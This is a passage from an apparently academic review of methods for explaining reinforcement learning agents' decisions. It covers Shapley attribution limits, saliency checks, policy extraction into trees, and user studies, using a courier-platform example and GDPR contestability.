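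The alternative is to fill in each unknown input independently of the others. The arrow then gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0, which is correct. But the program has to compute what the car would do at a sign that points right and shows 2 miles, which doesn't exist. Beechey and colleagues prefer their own version because a network's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They add that networks tend to use every input a little, so an input that plays no part is rare. Their choice is reasonable for studying an agent, but a controller who must name the data "actually applied" would be safer with the alternative.

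Computing time is a practical limit. The largest example in both papers is a version of the puzzle game Minesweeper with 16 squares, which already has 65,536 combinations of known and unknown inputs. An agent with 38 inputs, like the bike-sharing agent that Gajcin and colleagues studied, would have about 275 billion. Agents with more inputs need estimates, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers these.

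### Two rules with the same Shapley values

Even exact Shapley values can leave out what a courier most needs to know. Suppose one platform pauses couriers who have both recent complaints and a rating below 4.5, while another pauses couriers who meet at least one of those conditions. A courier meets both, and each platform compares this courier with a baseline courier who meets neither. In the table, 1 means a pause.

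| Conditions the courier meets | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Complaints only | 0 | 1 |
| Low rating only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the "and" rule, adding the complaints changes the result only if the rating is already included, so they contribute 0 when added first and 1 when added second. Under the "or" rule, they contribute 1 when added first and 0 when added second. Their average contribution is 0.5 under both rules, and so is the rating's.

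Both platforms could therefore truthfully tell the courier that complaints and rating counted equally. If the complaints turned out to be about somebody else, the first platform would have to offer jobs again, while the second would still pause the courier because of the low rating. The courier cannot tell from the scores whether disputing the complaints is worth the effort, but could tell from a counterfactual explanation.

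A defender of Shapley values could reply that the example depends on the baseline. If the platforms instead compared the courier with a workforce in which half the couriers meet each condition and the two conditions are independent, each input would get 0.375 under the "and" rule and 0.125 under the "or" rule. Someone who knew the baseline and the two candidate rules could then tell from these values which rule applied.

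The platform could also report an interaction score, which is the effect of the two inputs together minus the effect of each alone. With the original baseline, the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the "and" rule and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the "or" rule. That solves the problem for two inputs, but 38 inputs have 703 pairs, and larger groups can also interact.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of ambiguity affects every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. In their setup, someone who sees only the attribution scores has to choose between two accounts of how a model behaves near a person's data, such as whether the output rises or falls as one input increases. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output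 for the baseline. Linear means that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the person's data.

An example with one input shows why attribution scores fail. Suppose a model scores couriers by the share of their deliveries that are late. It gives one courier 0.6, and the baseline average is 0.4, so a complete method must attribute the difference of 0.2 to that input. Suppose a second model has the same output for this courier and the same baseline average. Near the courier's current share of late deliveries, the first model's score rises with lateness and the second's falls. The attribution is 0.2 for both, so the courier can't tell from it whether delivering faster would help or hurt.

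The general proof works in the same way. It fixes any behaviour near the person's data and then bends the model further away until the attribution equals any chosen number. For every test that uses only the attribution, the result is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the test's worst-case chance of recognising one kind of model, and specificity is its worst-case chance of recognising the other. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always giving the same answer gives 1 for one and 0 for the other. No test based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

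The theorem needs two further assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the person's value, and the baseline must include values outside that range. Second, the model must come from a family that contains piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do. A policy network is also a function from inputs to outputs, so the theorem covers an agent's choice in a single state as well as a credit score. It does not directly cover the version of Shapley values that Beechey and colleagues prefer, because that version isn't linear when inputs are correlated. For the same reason, that version can credit an input the agent ignores.

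The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular explanation is wrong. Attribution is reliable for models that only add up weighted inputs. The *gradient*, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, is reliable for small enough changes. Real training may also produce models like those in the proof only rarely.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested that last possibility with classifiers on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test cases. They then checked whether the attributions showed which way an input moved the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular data, simpler methods did much better, including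 gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the person's data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The experiments did not include agents, but a courier's record is tabular, so the results suggest that a platform should not choose SHAP by default.

The paper also proves that it works to run the model many times on altered inputs, which is much simpler. If a model has ten inputs and its output cannot change faster than its inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects this sensitivity more than 90% of the time when it exists, with no false alarms.

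### Inputs that go together

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked by the program Lean, that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because training can produce several equally good models that rely on different inputs. If couriers on late shifts get most of the complaints, one model may rely on the shift and another on the complaints. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two models, but a stable one has to stay the same, and a complete one cannot leave the two inputs unranked.

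This matters less for a single legal explanation, because the courier is entitled to an account of the model that made the decision, and a ranking can be faithful to that one model. But if the platform retrains its agent every night, it shouldn't tell couriers that complaints are generally the most important factor, because the order could change with each retraining.

Scoring related inputs as a group may avoid part of the difficulty. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributing outputs to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for attribution to groups. A platform could report one score for "complaints and shift", which would be easier to defend but less useful to a courier who can dispute a complaint but not change the shift.

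### Randomising the network

Another way to test an attribution method is to destroy what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, either in a single layer or in successive layers until none of the originals remained, and compared the maps before and after. A map that looks the same for a random network cannot be showing what the trained network learned. They also compared maps from networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn.

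Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights did. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and the related Guided Grad-CAM, failed, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Guided Backpropagation traces an output back through the network and keeps only the positive signals. Both methods produce sharp maps that look convincing, but the maps depended little on the network's weights or its training data.

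*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends the methods that failed the randomisation test by showing that the outcome depends on the pictures used. If a picture contains a single object, a map for a random network may highlight the same outline as a map for a trained one, because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one.

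This reply weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but it doesn't show that the method is reliable in general. The researchers could recognise a good map only because they had built the task so that one object mattered. Nobody knows in advance which inputs matter to a real agent, and the paper acknowledges that the correct map is normally unknown.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied randomisation tests to agents trained on four Atari games. Maps made with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the weights of the network's output layer, which produces a score for each action. This fits the weakness in the formula for S, which adds up changes in all the scores whether or not they affect the choice. Huber and colleagues fixed the problem by measuring the change for one action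 only. The corrected version is therefore the better one to use when explaining why an agent chose one action over another.

### Moving the bricks

Even a map that depends on the weights can mislead people about what the agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, including 40 that inferred from the map what the agent had learned. Only 3 of the 46 had support from further experiments. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

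Atrey and colleagues then tested some such claims. Their best-known example comes from Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel at one side, and the ball then bounces around behind the wall. Saliency maps are bright around the tunnel, and people had concluded that the agents learn to aim at tunnels.

If the agent had learned a general idea of a tunnel, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues used a version of the game that let them change the objects themselves, not just the pixels, so every altered screen was still a valid game position, unlike a blurred one. In one test they shifted the bricks sideways, and in another they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The bright area did not follow the tunnel consistently, and even the fully mirrored position did not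 give a mirrored map. The agent seems to have learned something about particular places on the screen rather than a general idea of a tunnel.

Atrey and colleagues also tested an agent on Amidar, a game in which the player moves around a grid while avoiding enemies. Maps suggested that the agent used the score shown on the screen. When they altered the displayed score in several ways, the agent played worse by varying amounts, but the maps stayed similar. The score affected the agent's play, but the maps did not show how much.

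Atrey and colleagues tested only two games and one kind of agent, and an agent may know how to use a tunnel on the left without recognising one on the right. Then "the agent aims at this tunnel" would be true and "the agent aims at tunnels" would be false. We can tell these claims apart by moving the bricks, but not from the saliency map alone. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, which experiments then have to confirm.

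A platform could make the same mistake with couriers. If an attribution method gives a high score to complaints about a courier, a manager may conclude that the agent has learned to recognise rude couriers, when it may only have learned that complaints are common on certain routes.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine whether an explanation that describes the model correctly would also help someone overturn a decision. They conclude that common explanation methods show at most that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the person's case.

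In one example, a model refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344. The counterfactual explanation was that it would have accepted a request for 1,382. This looks absurd, because a slightly larger loan should not be easier to get. Two such similar requests should presumably get the same answer, so the model must be wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be accepting the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

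The paper proves the point with a simple example. Suppose an applicant's true chance of repaying is x, and the bank wants to lend to anyone whose chance is above 0.5. A faulty model accepts people with x between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused and learns that the model would have accepted someone at 0.26. This reveals an error, but the applicant was correctly refused, and the person at 0.26 should have been refused too. The paper proves similar limits for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for a rule, such as "the loan runs for more than 31 months", under which the decision almost never changes. It has no theorem about Shapley values and dismisses one version of them in a footnote.

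This is mathematically sound, and it also applies to agents. "With no recent complaints, you would have received jobs" doesn't show that the pause was a mistake. By the platform's own standards, the pause was a mistake only if the true risk of losing the client was below about 23.5%.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision. One is that equally good models disagree about the person. Suppose the platform trains its agent 20 times with different random starting weights, and 13 of the resulting agents would pause the courier while 7 would offer jobs. Whichever answer is right, at least 7 agents are wrong, so the estimated chance that an agent trained this way gets this courier wrong is at least 35%. Even if all 20 agreed, they could all be wrong in the same way.

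Another kind of evidence shows that the data about the person were wrong and that the correct data would have led to a different decision. To check this, the person needs what the paper calls *what-if* access, the ability to run the model on other inputs. The last kind is new information that the model did not use, such as proof that a restaurant caused the delays behind both complaints.

In the argument about wrong data, counterfactual explanations have a larger role than the paper's title suggests. Suppose the courier can prove that both complaints were about somebody else. They also need to show that the agent would have acted differently with the correct record, and can use the explanation "with no recent complaints, you would have received jobs" to do so. Freiesleben and colleagues have shown that an explanation is not enough when the courier only suspects an error, but this courier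 has proof, and the two together can overturn the decision.

Their theorems also do not fully support their legal conclusion that common explanation methods alone are not an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. Article 22(3) does not require the controller to supply proof that the decision was wrong, and *Dun & Bradstreet* left open the possibility that a counterfactual could be enough for a credit profile. People can also contest a decision on ethical grounds, which the paper deliberately sets aside. A courier could object, for example, that the platform's rewards ignore the courier's lost earnings.

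### Running the policy on other inputs

What-if access is much the same as the repeated runs that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The platform runs the policy on a different record instead of summarising the policy in scores. Four runs are enough to tell the "and" rule from the "or" rule. For the agent with five complaint counts, the courier could enter 1 and see a pause, then enter 0 and see an offer. The results come from the policy that made the decision, so they cannot misdescribe it in the way a surrogate model can.

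The altered records still have to make sense, as the altered game positions did in Breakout. If complaints lower a courier's rating, someone who removes the complaints must also correct the rating, or the policy will respond to a record that no courier could have. The platform also has to use the version of the policy that made the decision and switch off random exploration.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to what-if access, because a right to an explanation can cover any evidence that helps them understand a decision. No court has held this, and platforms would object that enough queries could reveal how their systems work. *Dun & Bradstreet* suggests a compromise in which the platform would give the authority or court full access to the policy and let the courier test a limited number of records.

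Each run covers only one state. To explain why a courier lost work over two months, the platform would also need a simulator of customers and couriers, and the explanation would be only as accurate as the simulator.

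## Computer experiments on readable replacements for the policy

Running a policy on altered records shows what it does with one record at a time, while a decision tree can show the whole policy as a series of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. The small courier agent's policy needs only one question, which is whether the courier has any recent complaints. Researchers have tried to build such trees, and other readable models, for agents that run on neural networks. They test how large a readable policy has to be and how well it performs the original task.

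### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced the best-known method, VIPER. It trains a decision tree to imitate a finished network:

1. Let the network act, and record each state it meets with the action it takes.
2. Draw a training sample from the record, favouring states in which a wrong action would be costly.
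3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Let the tree act. Run the network on every state the tree reaches, and add the network's choice of action to the record.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the tree that performs best in tests.

Step 4 prepares the tree for the states that its own mistakes lead to. The courier agent pauses people after one complaint, so a record of its decisions would include few couriers with four complaints. A tree that wrongly kept offering jobs after one complaint would soon have to handle such couriers with little training for it.

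The weighting in step 2 comes from the Q-values. The loss from following the tree in state s is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − Q(s, the tree's action)

This is the reward the agent would give up by taking the tree's action once and then returning to the network's policy. VIPER samples each state in proportion to the largest possible loss there:

w(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q-value in s

For the courier agent, the weights are 4.6 for no complaints, 2.2 for one, 9 for two, 15.8 for three and 22.6 for four. Mistakes about couriers with one complaint count least when VIPER fits the tree, because the platform loses little from such mistakes. But those couriers lose as much work from a pause as any others, and they need a correct explanation just as much. A platform that wanted a tree for explanations could instead weight states by the harm to the courier.

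| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong, played against a wall | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

A node is either a question or a final action. The scores on the first three tasks are the highest possible. The weighting made the trees much smaller. Without it, the same procedure needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly.

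Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. A tree is a set of comparisons, so a program called a solver can search for starting positions from which it would fail. In the simplified Pong, the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle wavered and could miss. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. A platform that used a tree to make its decisions could prove in the same way that the tree never pauses a courier with a clean record.

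### Why agreement at each step misleads

The solver found a fault in the tree that the original Pong network did not have. The tree had matched the network's perfect score of 21–0 but still behaved differently, so equal scores do not show that a tree makes the same decisions as the network it replaces.

Agreement per step, the simplest measure of fidelity, has its own problem when decisions come in sequence. Suppose tree and network agree on 99% of steps and each disagreement is independent of the others. The chance of no disagreement in 100 steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. Over the 480 decisions in a courier's 40-hour week, the chance is far smaller:

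| Agreement per step | No disagreement in 100 steps | No disagreement in 480 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 62% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% |

Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent, because a tree that is wrong about one kind of courier will be wrong about that courier repeatedly. In the extreme case, a tree with 99% agreement would be right about every decision for 99 couriers and wrong about every decision for the hundredth. Most couriers would be better off than if the errors were independent, but the hundredth could not tell from the 99% average that the tree was wrong about them.

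Bastani and colleagues also proved that ranking two imitations by how often they agree with the agent can put them in the wrong order. In their example, an agent walks along a corridor. The best policy is to go left and turn off just before the end to collect a reward of T. An imitation that always goes left differs from the agent only at the turning, but it gets no reward. An imitation that always goes right differs almost everywhere, but it reaches another reward that is less than 1 short of T. As an explanation of the agent, "always go left" would be correct about nearly every step but wrong about the one that decided the outcome. "Always go right" would describe almost nothing the agent did, even though it leads to nearly the same reward.

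An imitation that acts on its own can also drift away from the agent. If its training counts all disagreements equally, the guaranteed limit on the reward it loses can grow with the square of the number of steps. If each disagreement is instead weighted by how much reward it would lose, the limit grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided the imitation is accurate where mistakes lose a lot of reward. The proof does not cover VIPER, because the usual way of fitting a tree lacks a mathematical property that the proof assumes.

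### Policy graphs

A policy graph shows the action for each state, as a tree does, and also what tends to happen next. Each node stands for a group of similar states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. Saulières describes several versions, including Topin and Veloso's, which groups states by the agent's action and by which inputs mattered to it, and CAPS, which adds a plain-language sentence to each group.

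The courier agent's graph needs only two nodes, "no recent complaints: offer jobs" and "recent complaints: pause". If customers complain about 1 in 100 deliveries, the arrow from the first node to the second has a probability of 39% per 50 deliveries. The arrow back depends only on time, so the graph shows that a paused courier can only wait, which the tree omits.

Each probability is an average over a group, so it may be wrong for everyone in that group. For example, if half the paused couriers will certainly return to work next week and the other half certainly won't, the arrow would show 50%, even though each courier's probability of returning is either 0% or 100%.

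In one kind of graph in Saulières's survey, researchers describe states with statements they write by hand, such as "the courier has a recent complaint". People can use the graph to answer three questions: what the agent will do in a certain kind of state, when it takes a certain action, and why it did not take a certain action in a given state, which is usually what a courier who has received no jobs is asking.

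### Voronoi regions and logical rules

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, replace the network with a set of simple formulas, each a weighted sum of the inputs. Their method first trains one formula for all states to match the network's recorded actions. It then uses the agent's own value estimates to find states where the formula's action scores badly, and places new centre points among them. Each centre gets its own formula, which applies to every state closer to that centre than to any other. This way of dividing up the states is called a Voronoi diagram.

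| Task | Network's score | Score with formulas | Number of formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Goal (reaching a corner while avoiding a pit) | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

The figures are averages over 20 runs. Placing the centres at random gave similar scores on the three easier tasks but needed about two to three times as many formulas.

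The simplest results are easy to read. In Mountain Car, a car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. One run produced only three formulas, and the last is a constant forward push for the final climb. The walking robot has 24 inputs, so 117 formulas contain about 2,800 weights for each output, and the robot still loses 28% of its score. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any insight. If a courier learned that their record was closest to centre 37, the statement would be true but would give them little to dispute.

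In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) produced rules much closer to ordinary language. Inductive logic programming searches for the shortest set of logical rules that fits recorded examples. The researchers first defined a vocabulary by hand, including terms for a nearby shelf and for what a robot is carrying. The program then derived rules from the runs of two warehouse robots. One of these rules, put into words, is that the robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one square to the north.

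The rule makes sense, but the full set of rules explained only a minority of what the robots did. Veronese and colleagues measured the *activation rate*, which is how often the rules imply an action when the agent takes it. For the full set, the rate peaked at almost 30%. Even this figure overstates how well the rules match the agent's behavior, because the measure ignores cases where the rules imply an action that the agent did not take. On the courier platform, for example, the rule "pause everyone" would have an activation rate of 100% for pauses.

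The rules for loading a shelf were much more reliable than those for moving around, and stayed more reliable in larger warehouses. A platform might find an accurate rule for one kind of decision, such as pausing a courier, but none for assigning routes. Veronese and colleagues also found that the rules kept changing after the robots' rewards had levelled off, so a platform that retrains its agent can't infer from steady profits that last month's rules still apply.

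### Explaining a pattern across many runs

Some problems can't be seen in any single decision. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. Each choice of the song may be reasonable, so explaining one choice would miss the fault. BXRL, short for behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning, aims to explain the pattern instead.

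To do this, the user defines a *behaviour measure*, a function m that turns a policy π into a single number:

m: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ the real numbers. A higher number means that the policy displays the behaviour more strongly. Suppose couriers suspect that the agent gives part-timers the worst routes. The measure could compare two records that are identical except for contracted hours:

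m(π) = π(late route | part-time) − π(late route | full-time)

If the agent assigns late routes to the part-timer with probability 0.60 and to the full-timer with probability 0.35, m is 0.25. The couriers' question is then why m is so high. Averaging m over many pairs of records would make it depend less on any one example.

Rachum and colleagues demonstrated such a measure with a simulated car on a busy motorway. They picked six situations in which the agent had changed lanes or sped up, then crashed two steps later. They averaged the probability that the policy would repeat those actions. During training, the agent first learned to avoid crashes by driving slowly in the right-hand lane. Later it sped up and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for the extra collisions.

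They worked out that last explanation from the rewards, not with a BXRL method. The paper defines the problem and proposes how to adapt three existing methods, but does not implement the adaptations. One adapted method would search for the smallest change to a policy that reduces the behaviour to a chosen level. The hard part is choosing the situations in which to measure the behaviour. For example, a measure of overtaking that uses only cases where the next car is 20 metres ahead will miss a policy that overtakes at 10 metres.

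BXRL seems more useful to a regulator or a trade union than to one courier with an access request. A measure of 0.25 is evidence of how the platform treats part-timers in general, but it doesn't explain why the agent sent a particular courier out late on a given day.

### Describing the agent or replacing it

The legal status of a readable model depends on whether it makes the decision. *Dun & Bradstreet* requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and a surrogate tree describes a different procedure that usually gives the same answer as the network. If the platform deploys the tree instead of the network, the tree is the procedure applied, however badly it imitates the network.

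Suppose the network pauses couriers with at least one complaint, and the tree pauses those with at least two. A courier with two complaints is told "we pause couriers who have at least two complaints" and gets one withdrawn. If the network makes the decisions, the courier stays paused, so the explanation was false. The explanation is true if the tree makes the decisions, because the courier then gets jobs again.

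If the platform deploys the tree, it probably doesn't have to explain the calculations of the network that trained it, because that network shaped the tree's thresholds but never processed this courier's data to reach the decision. No court has ruled on this. The platform could say that it built the tree to copy a system trained to avoid losing clients, but it should not say that it estimated a 50% risk of losing a client, because the tree made no such estimate.

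### The argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should not rely on opaque models with explanations attached. Explanations "must be wrong", she writes, because a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody can tell in advance which cases those are.

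Even a surrogate that always agrees with the original model may not explain it, since the surrogate can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. According to Rudin, COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

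This argument is convincing against surrogates, but not against every post-hoc explanation. A statement such as "With no recent complaints, you would have received jobs" doesn't have to reproduce the whole model to be correct. It is incomplete, but the platform can confirm that it is exactly true by running the policy once.

Rudin disputes the most common objection to her view, that readable models perform worse. She argues that they need not, at least where the data consist of meaningful categories. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical faults in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped the team correct errors in the data. These examples all involve predictions about single cases, and the evidence for agents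 is mixed. VIPER's trees lost no performance at Pong and 4% on the running robot, while Voronoi regions lost 28% on the walking robot. A courier's record resembles Rudin's data more than it resembles data on a robot's joints, so a platform should at least have to test a readable policy before claiming that it would perform too poorly.

A second objection is the size of the trees. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through VIPER's deep trees themselves, although a computer can always list the rules that led to an action. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to understand the whole policy, but it matters less to a single courier, who needs only the path from the top of the tree to their own result. In Bastani and colleagues' comparison on Pong, no path could contain more than 16 questions,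 even in trees with hundreds of nodes. The platform would still have to shorten such a path, since some of its questions may have made no difference to the result.

The objection about opaque inputs is the hardest to answer. VIPER's Pong tree received the position and speed of the ball and paddle, which another program had extracted from the screen images. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent readable agents for games often assume a neural network that identifies the objects. A platform could likewise deploy a tree with one question, "Is the courier's reliability score below 0.4?", and calculate the score with a network. The tree would be easy to read but would explain almost nothing. After *SCHUFA*, the score might count as the decision, in which case the platform would have to explain how it produced the score.

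### Justification instead of explanation

Some lawyers think a technical account is the wrong thing to ask for. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from the reasons that support it. We expect a judge to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the firing of their neurons. Górski wants banks to justify credit decisions in the same way. In earlier studies by Górski and colleagues, lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of common explanation methods.

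Given a justification such as "You had two complaints, and our contract allows a pause after one", the courier could dispute whether the contract says that and whether the term is fair. The courier couldn't do this with a list of weights or a path through a tree from the models above. But a platform can write a good justification for a decision it made for another reason. If the agent paused the courier as a random test, the sentence about the contract would still be correct, but it would hide what happened. A justification therefore can't replace the account of the procedure that *Dun & Bradstreet* requires, though it could accompany one.

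The comparison with judges is also weak because having to give reasons affects a human decision-maker in ways it does not affect a finished model. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve the decision, to let people challenge it, to respect the autonomy of the people involved, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Much of this works through pressure on the person deciding. A judge who has to write down reasons thinks more carefully and worries about colleagues and appeals, but a finished model produces the same output whether or not anyone explains it later.

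Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations of AI decisions to the people affected fail at the first three purposes and succeed at the fourth. They consider that dangerous, because a convincing explanation can make people accept a decision they ought to challenge. Górski's proposal carries the same danger, since a good justification is meant to persuade. However, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' conclusion about challenges is too broad, because it rests on methods whose output is unreliable or unintelligible to most people. A courier who knows the true rule of a deployed tree can check the complaints against it. The researchers also acknowledge that they offer no alternative.

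A justification can do more than persuade if the platform is required to apply it consistently. If two complaints justify a pause, the platform's log should not show many couriers with two complaints who kept working. A regulator could check this without examining the network.

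## Experiments with people who receive the explanations

Even if an explanation matches the agent exactly, the courier may misread it or not know what to do with it. Measuring how often that happens requires experiments with people. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers who explain agents routinely skip such experiments. Those who run them often just ask participants how confident they feel or how well they think they understand. Gyevnar and Towers want tests of what people can do with an explanation. Several such tests exist, and most use games.

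### Reward bars and saliency maps

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. In two-hour sessions, participants watched an agent play a strategy game built for the experiment. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

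Participants first predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice. One group also saw saliency maps. Another saw reward decomposition, shown as bars for each kind of future reward the agent expected. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a list of facts, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score.

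People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005, so a gap this large would appear about once in 200 experiments if the explanations had no effect). Taken together, everyone who saw reward bars also did better than everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086).

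The explanations had no consistent effect on predictions. Accuracy depended on the situation and did not improve during the session. At one decision point, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that threatened a friend. At three others, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. Some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen, while a participant with neither got one of these decisions right by assuming that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

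The most interesting result for the right to contest is that some participants noticed a fault in the agent without being asked to look for one. The agent predicted large penalties for hurting its friends even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned its estimates while still taking random actions, some of which hit friends, and the estimates still reflected those accidents after the random actions stopped. Only eight participants noticed, and all eight had seen the reward bars. A courier shown a similar breakdown might notice that the platform's agent greatly overestimates how often it will lose clients.

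### Answers to "why" and "why not"

A causal model describes which things affect which others. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, used one to answer questions about an agent that plays StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and armies. Their model is a graph of quantities in the game, including supply depots, barracks, army units and destroyed enemy buildings. Arrows show which quantities affect which, and each arrow belongs to an action. The method works as follows:

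1. The researchers draw the arrows by hand.
2. While the agent trains, a program records what happens and fits an equation to each arrow, which predicts how the action changes the quantity.
3. To answer "Why did you do A?", the program follows the arrows from A to the rewards. It reports the action's immediate effect and the quantities that directly produce the reward, and leaves out the steps between them.
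4. To answer "Why not B?", it also traces the arrows from B, estimates the conditions under which B would have been the better choice, and reports what differs.

In the paper's example, someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model estimates that barracks would be the better choice if it had three. The explanation given is that the agent built the depot to have more of them, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The equivalent explanation for the courier would be "We did not offer you jobs because pausing you makes the client more likely to stay, and clients bring in income."

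That answer is easy to follow, but the agent never used the graph. Madumal and colleagues tested how well the fitted equations predicted an agent's next action. The simplest version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot. A controller that relied on such a graph could give a sensible reason that played no part in the decision.

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly into four groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing. Those who received explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions about each clip. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

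| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| List of relevant quantities | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, and the group without explanations scored barely higher. Counting only correct answers, people with causal explanations got about 5.5 of the 8 clips right, and people without explanations got about 4.2. The causal group did significantly better than the two lowest-scoring groups, but the group with more detail did not.

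Participants also found the causal explanations more satisfying and more complete than the lists. Although they could predict the agent better with the causal explanations, they did not report understanding it significantly better, and their trust in it did not differ significantly.

### Showing people the moments that matter

A platform could show people a selection of the agent's behaviour instead of explaining one action. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects moments by how much depends on the agent's choice, measured as the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values.

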